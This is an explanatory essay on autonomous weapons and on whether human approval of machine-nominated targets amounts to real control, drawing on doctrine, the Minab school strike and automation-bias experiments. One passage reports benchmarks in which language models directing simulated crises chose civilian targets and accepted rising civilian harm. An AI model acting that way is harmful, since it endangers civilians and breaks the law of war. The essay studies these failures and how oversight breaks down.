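The last row has to change because nobody can undo a shot. The commander in the story could have ordered the vehicle to turn round, so late approval still mattered. If the robot at the bridge fires outside its limits, approval a minute later changes nothing for whoever was standing there. Two existing rules already point towards the stricter default. The American directive requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area to stop or seek further input, and the French ethics committee's rule allows only the chain of command to change a mission's targets.

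The reporting condition is also harder to write. A vehicle can measure a 5 percent delay, but nobody has a formula for when civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the commander has to use a cruder substitute, such as a distance from people. The robot will then sometimes hold fire when a soldier could lawfully have shot, which is acceptable in many places but not if the bridge is about to fall.

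An order to fire at 95 percent confidence can carry a different risk of error from one hour to the next, because the reliability of that figure depends on conditions. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. A commander might rely on that figure in ordinary light, with objects like those in the sensor's training data. In fog, or if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the software, the same figure may be worth little.

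The more an order leaves the machine to interpret, the less the commander has decided. *Warfare* (2026) describes a self-aiming rifle that may choose when to shoot but works only after a person has selected the target, which leaves very little to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, and about an uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum with no clear boundary. The mine carries out a decision by matching a measured sound, but the boat comes close to making one because classifying a contact as a threat requires judgement. By that standard, "enemy ground robots on this bridge" is a fairly good order and "anything hostile near the bridge" is a bad one.

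### Weapons that already work this way

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that work within parameters that designers or operators set beforehand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites anti-radar and anti-tank weapons, and long-range missiles that pick one ship from a group. These precedents are good evidence that commanders accept decisions made in advance, but each one covers only decisions made within that weapon's limits.

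People choose the ship that the torpedo will attack, and the torpedo's run is short. The mine attacks only targets that fit a narrow description, but it may wait a very long time for one.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the first one entered service aboard the USS Coral Sea in 1980, and the gun can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill by itself. The crew decides whether to put it in automatic mode. After that, the limits on what it fires at are largely physical. Its range is only about a mile, and according to public descriptions of its software, it ignores contacts that are moving away from the ship or are outside a set range of speeds. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The Dutch navy's comparable gun, Goalkeeper, fires autonomously only in open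 water against fast incoming missiles, according to van Diggelen and colleagues. The current Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats, for which speed and direction are much weaker evidence of an attack.

Such limits reduce errors without eliminating them. In 1989 a Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone in an exercise, then kept firing at the falling wreck and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, another Phalanx locked on to decoy material that the battleship Missouri had released and hit the battleship with four rounds. Leaving the gun inactive is also risky. When Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, its Phalanx was on standby because the crew expected no attack.

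The Harpy drone leaves much more to the machine than the Phalanx does. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it fully autonomous, and IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. The drone is limited mainly by the type of target it attacks, since it homes in on radar signals and few civilian objects emit similar ones. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for about nine hours, so time limits it much less than it limits the Phalanx. A seeker that detects radio signals also cannot detect people living beside the transmitter.

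These precedents mostly concern machines that attack other machines or large vessels, often far from civilians. They support the bridge order reasonably well, at least if the bridge is remote, but offer much less support for ordering a robot to shoot enemy soldiers in a village.

### Arkin's claim about frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, goes further and argues that robots might one day apply the law of war better than people do. Soldiers who are frightened, angry or exhausted sometimes shoot people they should not, and machines have none of those feelings. A robot can also let the other side shoot first, because an army can replace it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Arkin's proposed mechanism, an "ethical governor", which is a control module that contains the law of war and the operation's rules of engagement and regulates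 the robot's decisions accordingly.

Under a bounded order, the commander makes the legal judgement and the machine stays within it. Arkin goes further and would have the machine itself apply the law to whatever it meets.

The argument's claim about people is plausible. As *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* notes, soldiers under combat stress can become violent without inhibition. This lowers the standard a robot would have to beat, but does not show that any robot beats it.

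Recent evidence about machines comes mostly from testing language models on military scenarios. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on compliance with the law of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31 percent. A robot out of contact with its base would need software that runs on board, so the lower score may be more relevant. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 percent. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), the leading models scored above 93 percent in most categories and handled explicit rules of engagement well, but even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

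In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models direct the fighting in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, and the share of breaches ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model can evidently escalate without feeling fear.

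AI has advanced quickly, and newer models may do much better on all these tests. Even then, a robot would have to work out from its sensors what a written scenario can simply state, such as that a building is a hospital. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* makes this objection to the governor, which can apply the right rule only after the robot has classified people correctly. Humans also find this classification very hard when fighters wear no uniform. The paper nevertheless accepts that robots might at some point become statistically better soldiers.

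*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a more theoretical objection. It uses variations on the trolley problem in which a machine provably cannot meet the standard set for it, for instance because two of its goals conflict. This would refute a promise of perfect behaviour, but Arkin's case requires only that a machine do better than a soldier, who would face the same conflict. Arkin also doesn't treat the matter as settled. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2016) list military advantages of autonomy, such as letting one soldier do the work of many, but write that serious ethical concerns "remain unaddressed".

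Arkin's governor is easier to defend if it acts only as a veto. The commander would set the outer limits, and the governor could stop the robot from firing within them but could never add a target. An error by the governor might lose a military opportunity or let an unlawful shot through, but it could not widen the commander's order.

### The time between order and strike

A speaker quoted in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of these weapons to three fears: that machines have their own ideas about whom to harm, that people have no role in the decision, and that machines know too little to be accurate. A bounded order reasonably answers the first two fears but does much less about the third. The commander may also know too little, because the order is written before the events it governs, and Van Diggelen and colleagues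 concede that the earlier a person decides, the less accurate the information about the circumstances will be. Yet the law requires an attacker to suspend an attack that has become unlawful.

How long an order can safely last depends more on how fast the relevant facts can change than on a fixed number of minutes. Suppose the commander checks the bridge and sees nobody within a kilometre. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour could be there in 12 minutes, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour in one. At sea, a fishing boat 20 kilometres away and moving at 10 knots would need over an hour. The hour-long order at the bridge therefore lasts many times longer than the commander's knowledge, while the same order on an empty sea might not outlast it.

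The simplest reply from defenders of bounded orders is to make the orders short-lived, which designers can do by building expiry into the software. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a simulation of drones and ground robots, a mission went ahead in all 20 runs when the supervisor took 10 seconds to authorise it, and in none when the supervisor took 20 seconds. The cut-off depended partly on how long the system kept its data about the threat. A short lifetime guards against acting on old evidence but gives the supervisor less time to think, so designers should allow for the expected decision time when they set it.

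Limiting an order to a small area helps because the commander can learn more about the area and fewer people can enter it unnoticed. This helps less in a town, where civilians may already be inside the area, hidden by walls.

Recall lets the commander act on news that arrives after the order. According to Janes, a defence publisher quoting the manufacturer, the operator of the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has control up to the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. IAI offers it with both a fully autonomous mode and one with a person in the loop. Recall works only if the communications link holds and someone notices in time that the situation has changed.

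The ICRC's restriction to targets that are military by nature also helps keep the decision about what to attack valid, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective when the weapon arrives. The restriction does little for the decision about how much civilian harm to accept, because a bus could stop beside the tank in the meantime. The ICRC would therefore also keep these weapons away from civilians.

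These limits work best together, but they make the weapon less useful. An order that covers one remote bridge for five minutes, with an operator ready to cancel it, is quite safe but saves little effort compared with having the operator fire the gun. Commanders will gain most from long orders over large areas, but those are also the orders for which they have the worst information.

Bounded orders are hardest to defend when the targets are people. An enemy soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands in a couple of seconds, so even an order valid for only one minute may be out of date when the robot fires. The robot would have to recognise the surrender and hold fire by itself. The commander's earlier decision then no longer settles whether the shot is lawful, and the case for bounded orders depends on Arkin's claim about what machines can judge.

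## Whether sensing and navigation can be separated from the decision to use force

The American directive, the Red Cross proposal and the bounded order all assume that people can separate a robot's sensing and navigation from the decision to shoot. Many officials and lawyers think a clear human choice of target is enough to separate them. Researchers who study military targeting answer that whatever finds, labels and ranks the possible targets has already shaped that choice.

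The case for separation is that a tool can shape a decision to use force without being part of the use of force. Scouts, maps and binoculars have long shaped what commanders see, and if that made them part of the use of force, a weather forecast would count too. Reserving the choice of target for a person also gives engineers a rule they can build to and gives investigators someone to question afterwards. Roorda (2015) goes further in *NATO's Targeting Process*, arguing that weapons may lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapon.

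The objection is that people can choose only among what they know about. Suppose the example robot's software marks three trucks at a crossroads, misses a fourth, and labels one of the three, a bread van, as a military vehicle. The operator still makes a real choice, but the software has determined the options. Recognition software differs in this way from binoculars, which magnify whatever is in front of them, because it leaves some things out and labels the rest.

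### One strike from the target list to the cockpit

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that the debate about autonomous weapons looks at too small a part of an attack. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, spoke with more than 50 military practitioners and took part in targeting courses and exercises. A shorter piece, Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), follows an F-16 sent to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound, at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Put together, the two accounts describe a strike that runs roughly like this:

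1. NATO's member states approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and the military commander turns their political aims into tasks.
2. Intelligence staff study how the enemy's forces fit together and put the compound forward. Others check whether the intelligence is correct, whether an attack would be lawful and whether it would serve the commander's aims.
3. Planners choose the type and number of bombs and estimate the harm to civilians.
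4. The commander approves the target and assigns it to an air unit.
5. The pilot receives a description, coordinates, aim points and the harm estimate, and flies to within range. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
6. Staff assess the damage, and their findings feed into the next round.

The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law, and in that weather probably never sees the compound. If the human decision occurs at the moment of release, the person making it knows the target only from a folder.

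Software can limit what people see at several of these steps. When Ekelhof wrote, analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the incoming drone footage, and the Pentagon had started Project Maven to have software find and label what was in it. Software that picks out clips for an analyst also determines which clips nobody watches, and a label such as "hostile intent" is already a conclusion. In step 3, a program called DCiDE helps estimate civilian harm, and a commander who reads a low figure has less reason to ask what is next to the target. By step 5, the pilot is working from coordinates and a cue. Each person sees less of the original evidence than the one before, so an early mistake becomes harder to notice.

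Ekelhof argues that human control is spread across the whole process leading to the use of force, so the software at the start matters as much as the weapon at the end, and possibly more. Ekelhof does not conclude that machines must weaken this control, since they could find connections that analysts miss and give commanders a better picture of the battlefield. Research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Ekelhof cites, found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training. This is a good reason to examine the whole process, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the process went wrong before AI played much part in it.

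A planned air strike is also quite different from a platoon's use of a ground robot. The robot's operator can look at the farmhouse, whereas the F-16 pilot could not look at the compound. But the pilot could rely on analysts and lawyers who had spent days or weeks on the target, while the operator may be the only person who checks what the software has marked.

### What it means to select a target

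*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from NATO's written doctrine, which sets out the stages for narrowing down targets. An object first goes on a list of candidates. If it passes legal and military checks, it moves to the joint target list, though some objects go on a restricted or no-strike list instead. The commander then approves a shorter, ranked list, and just before the attack someone must confirm that the object in view is the one on the list. A machine could in principle perform each of these tasks, but no existing system performs them all.

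The word "identify" causes similar trouble. Sari finds five meanings of it in the Geneva talks:

- noticing that something is there;
- confirming that an object is the one the attacker intended;
- matching an object to a stored profile;
- building that profile in advance;
- deciding that an object is a lawful target.

Two governments could agree that a person must identify every target and have quite different jobs in mind.

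Sari defines target selection broadly, so that it includes identification. Under this definition, sensing is part of selection, so the two are not completely separable, but people can still divide the tasks between themselves and the machine.

The line between sensing and the decision to use force can also move without any change to the hardware. The SPICE-250, an Israeli camera-guided bomb, normally attacks a target that the pilot has assigned to it. According to Sari, the manufacturer leaves it to the user's rules whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. With that upgrade, the same camera and much the same software would select targets as well as find the assigned one.

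Sari still firmly distinguishes weapons from decision-support software, because a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and any use of force. Some delegations in Geneva worry that this distinction lets a weapon escape the rules if a person simply approves whatever it proposes. Sari thinks the broad definition of selection solves this problem, but it does so only in part. Sari would also keep a clause in the June 2026 negotiating text that exempts a system when the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target, and someone who approves each proposal after a glance could arguably satisfy that clause.

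### How close each function is to force

A function can be closely tied to the use of force because a mistake in it may change who gets attacked, or because the weapon may be unable to work without it. The weapons review that Article 36 requires mostly uses the second criterion. According to Sari's survey of national rules, a weapon is something meant to kill, injure or damage, and a weapon system also includes the parts directly necessary for the weapon to operate, such as sensors, control equipment and communications links. States differ on whether to include platforms. The US Navy's legal handbook excludes those that launch or carry a weapon, while Swiss rules extend the review to platforms capable of deploying one.

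The table applies these definitions to the example robot, starting with the function furthest from force.

| Function | What a mistake can do | Could weapons review reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying food | Leave soldiers hungry | No, because the gun works without it |
| Carrying ammunition | Leave a gun empty or with the wrong rounds | It covers the ammunition, but normally not the carrier unless it feeds the gun directly |
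| Relaying a weapon's control signal | Delay or lose a command to fire or to stop | Yes, if the relay is part of the weapon's control link; doubtful for a general radio relay |
| Spotting | Leave the operator unaware of a target, or of a civilian | Yes, if the sensor is part of the weapon; doubtful if it only reports to a person |
| Identifying | Lead the operator to attack a bread van as a military truck | As for spotting |
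| Ranking | Send the first shots at the wrong object | As for spotting |

A review can cover the relay fairly easily, even though the relay does not affect the choice of target, because the gun cannot fire or receive an order to stop without it. Ranking software may strongly influence that choice and still go unreviewed because it runs on a laptop at headquarters. A state that wanted to review such software could rely on the broader wording of Article 36, which also covers a "means or method of warfare".

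Ranking comes last in the table because attackers rarely have time to examine every possible target. If software ranks 200 possible targets and the staff can examine only 50, the ranking in effect excludes the other 150. The American directive allows a machine to prioritise targets that an operator has already selected, which is much safer because a person has looked at every one.

How closely navigation is tied to the use of force depends on the robot's task. Navigation is easy to separate from force when a robot is hauling supplies such as water. It is impossible to separate in a munition like the bomb in the F-16 example, because navigating the bomb is aiming it, and an error of 200 metres could put it on the wrong building. Even an unarmed robot's route matters a little if an operator depends on its camera, because where the robot stops determines what the operator can see.

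### Treating the whole chain as a weapon system

The American directive has no rule for a robot that spots targets for a weapon on another machine. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington research institute, would fill that gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. They point out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and that software directing a force of drones could soon do the same. It could combine the sensor feeds, assign the targets and decide when to strike, while the drones carry out its instructions. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and connects them through a battlefield system called Delta.

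Their proposed definition covers any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This leaves out software whose proposals a person approves, which is the kind that concerns Ekelhof. Elsewhere they describe the scope as any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries, and senior officials could not review everything this description covered. A more workable rule would cover software that identifies or ranks targets, whether or not a person approves the result, but not software that plans routes and supplies.

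The CSIS paper argues that the United States should experiment with autonomy sooner and build one system that can direct every service's drones. So there is no obvious reason for it to exaggerate how much of the decision happens in software that the directive might not cover.

Sari's position and the CSIS paper's are closer than their definitions suggest. The June 2026 Geneva text describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components", and Sari reads this as allowing the autonomous functions to sit in different parts of the system. If the example robot sent targets to an armed drone, and the drone fired without anyone's approval, the pair would probably count as one autonomous weapon under both positions. The pair is harder to classify if a person decides whether the drone fires at the targets the robot sends.

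### A tank formation that has scattered

A scenario from Just Security shows how a human choice can come to depend on a sensor. Aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. Under the American directive, an operator may select the formation as a whole because it is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover.

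At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could cover 10 kilometres in just the 20 minutes before launch, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Whether the swarm may still attack depends on whether its sensors tracked the tanks in the meantime. If a drone kept every tank in view from the moment of selection, the tanks are still the ones the commander chose, however far apart they are. If the swarm lost them and now searches the area for tanks of the same model, it is selecting individual targets from a class, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive even though nobody has changed its software or orders.

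According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment. Hitting a different enemy tank in the area often makes little difference, since it is also a lawful target. But the commander judged the risk to civilians for a formation in one place, and attacking a tank hidden between two houses may carry a different risk. A stricter rule could follow Norway's military manual, which, Sari reports, requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of that person before the strike. Under a similar rule, the swarm would have to send a new picture back to the commander, or hold fire if the link is down.

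### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 war in Iran provides a case, though much of the evidence remains unpublished. On February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that more than 170 people died, most of them students. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to Air Force Times, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

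Klare reports that senior American officials have also said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System during the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system, made by the software company Palantir, lets staff plan a strike in one program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure does not measure how many suggestions people rejected. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role for Claude, reporting that it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

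The explanations of what went wrong come from press reports, many of them based on unnamed sources:

- In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, wrote that an initial inquiry pointed to an American strike and that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* added that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.
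- In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Investigators also found that an analyst's note about changes at the site had gone unnoticed and that separate computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
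- In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* relays this under a headline that makes Palantir's AI the origin of the strike, which is stronger than the finding it summarises.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The review was still unreleased in September, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It is therefore not publicly established whether Maven proposed the school, only displayed an entry that people had made years earlier,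 or played no part in that strike.

If the reports are broadly right, the case still counts against relying on human choice of target alone. People who were mistaken about the building approved it as a target on a list, and the weapons hit what they had approved. Erfan identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. A cruise missile that flies to preset coordinates does not select a target, so neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor the formal CSIS definition would have covered the strike.

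The case is much weaker as evidence that AI caused the mistake. An outdated entry could also have misled staff working with paper files, although staff who use software to handle far more targets in a day have less time to catch such an entry. The CNN account even suggests that people dismissed the software's warnings that the intelligence was old.

The law already covers more than the final decision to use force. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Danish and Norwegian military manuals, which Sari cites, state that attackers must still verify a target after it is put on an approved list, and must keep reassessing it until they strike. At Minab, the wall had been visible from space for about ten years.

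### Evidence that would show whether separation works

Armed forces could test whether a human choice separates sensing from force, most usefully by recording how often and why operators reject or change the targets a machine nominates. A low rejection rate is ambiguous by itself, because the software may be very good or the operators may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

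Planting errors in an exercise would help show whether people or the software are in effect choosing the targets. Testers could mix 20 errors, made up of schools, clinics and outdated entries, into 400 target nominations. If the reviewers caught 19 of them, their judgment would be a substantial check on the software, but if they caught four, it would add little. Testers could also shuffle the ranking at random. If the operators still attacked whatever was at the top, the ranking would be determining their choice.

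Testers need a different method to find what the software misses, because people can't reject a target or notice a civilian that it never showed them. They could have a second team search the same raw footage without the software, then compare the two sets of results.

For real operations, the records should include the age of the intelligence behind each nomination and any warnings people dismissed. The Senate's draft defence bill would require systems to keep target selection data and logic, and a CSIS paper calls for systematic analysis after each mission. Armed forces have good reasons to keep individual targets secret, but they could probably publish rejection rates for a whole campaign without helping an enemy much.

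## Whether operators who approve strikes really decide

When software finds, labels and ranks targets, an operator's approval is often the last check on its mistakes. But careful and careless approvals leave much the same record, so a recorded approval does not prove that anyone weighed whether to attack.

Suppose the example robot marks a person beside the farmhouse as an enemy machine gunner and asks its operator for permission to fire. For the answer to count as a decision, the operator needs:

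- time to examine the target before the chance to fire passes;
- information that does not depend on the robot's software, such as a report from a soldier nearby;
- the skill to notice when the software is wrong;
- freedom to refuse without punishment.

An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, refers to giving operators enough information for "deliberate, conscious, timely decisions". It also questions whether people can be an effective failsafe, given automation bias. The most obvious risk is that operators will have too little time. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets.

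Operators can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, a mistake psychologists call algorithm aversion. This is the opposite of automation bias, but an operator who refuses every proposal isn't exercising judgment either.

### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants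 could keep or change their answer.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers after receiving advice 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

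However, a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since good advice should change wrong answers. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task. Without any time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment therefore shows how people treat advice when they can barely judge the picture themselves, which is not a trained operator's situation.

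Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, and the civilians got 52 percent. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent.

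Those percentages overstate how careful both groups were, because they include trials in which the AI gave good advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. They probably overestimate aversion, because their analysis seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Under the experiment's design, cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516.

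The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets did respond sensibly to evidence about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

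### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to a robot much more often in two simulated drone missions described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but its opinions were in fact random.

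When the robot disagreed, participants in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. Participants in the online experiment reversed theirs in 67.3 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. A humanlike appearance mattered little, since participants also reversed their identification 65.1 percent of the time when a machine showed a conflicting assessment in a text box.

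Holbrook's participants could study the unmarked picture for as long as they liked, but nothing in it could settle the question. Perhaps this is why they gave way so much more often than the cadets, who could compare the AI's answer with a visible wing. An operator who sees only a map marker labeled "hostile" is closer to Holbrook's participants, and looking at the marker for longer would not help the operator check the label.

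Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser in a realistic command simulation. They then faced a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

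The robot and the human had almost the same influence, at 49 and 48 percent, so the cadets may have been responding to advice in general. Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot rule out that some changed their minds only because they were asked again. Still, a commander who wants an operator's own judgment about civilian harm should be careful about letting the software recommend an answer first.

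### What these tasks can show about combat

When experiments like these change only the advice, they can show that it caused participants to change their answers. The rates at which participants do so are much harder to apply to a battlefield. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and no participant in these studies was under fire or had a commander waiting for an answer.

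Laboratory tasks may exaggerate automation bias because the participants have little reason to check the system's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. When experts did tasks that matched their jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

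The aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias. Their AI was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 300 correct proposals in a row may be badly prepared to notice that the next one is wrong. The experiments also measured only how people responded to wrong advice, so they could not measure what people miss when the software never shows them a target or a civilian.

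### How many robots one person can supervise

Supervising more robots leaves less time for each approval. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. *FleetScape* (2026) explains it in terms of activity time, when a robot works without help, and interaction time, when it needs the operator. Dividing activity time by interaction time gives a rough maximum. If a robot can drive for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person might manage ten robots. If each robot needs five minutes because the operator has to check a proposed target properly, one person might manage only two.

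In field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one trained commander supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots in a mock city. Julie Adams, a robotics professor who helped lead the work, explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the commander chose "plays", as an American football quarterback does, and the robots carried them out. According to the university, body sensors showed that commanders were frequently overloaded for three to five minutes at a time, but they still completed their missions.

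The robots in these trials gathered information, and the commanders were not approving strikes. A few minutes of overload may do little harm when the robots are driving themselves around a block, but if a proposal to fire arrives in those minutes, the operator has to judge it while overloaded.

A single commander may also depend on several other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which divided the work among five human roles. One person turned the plan into swarm tactics, another watched the network and the robots' health, and the commander followed the situation without directly controlling the swarm. An army that counts only the person at the main screen will underestimate how many people it needs.

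Sudden changes in the number of robots can also make operators less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and report the colour of one that vanished. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but it fell after jumps of eight or more. This is a small study of an artificial task, and monitoring is the part of the job that software can most easily take over. Hunt and colleagues consider a single limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

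For approvals, limiting how many proposals an operator receives per hour would make more sense than limiting how many robots the operator supervises. Twenty robots that each propose a target every ten minutes produce 120 proposals an hour. An operator who did nothing else would have 30 seconds for each.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and an American F/A-18 on April 2, killing three aviators. Horowitz and Kahn describe both machine and human failures, in which the automated tracking and the system for recognising friendly aircraft went wrong and established practice favoured the automated settings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts the shootdowns among the most tragic consequences of automation bias.

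British investigators of the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the fullest picture of the airspace. The investigators also found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

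In the Tornado case a person gave approval, but the crew had little time and little independent information, and the Army's training had discouraged doubt and taught them to agree. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions in the organisation, not with an individual operator's bias. The crew's approval therefore should not be blamed on psychological weakness in a few soldiers.

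### Target approval in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

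Kahn and colleagues call the account that operators decided in seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They discuss the controversy only in a footnote.

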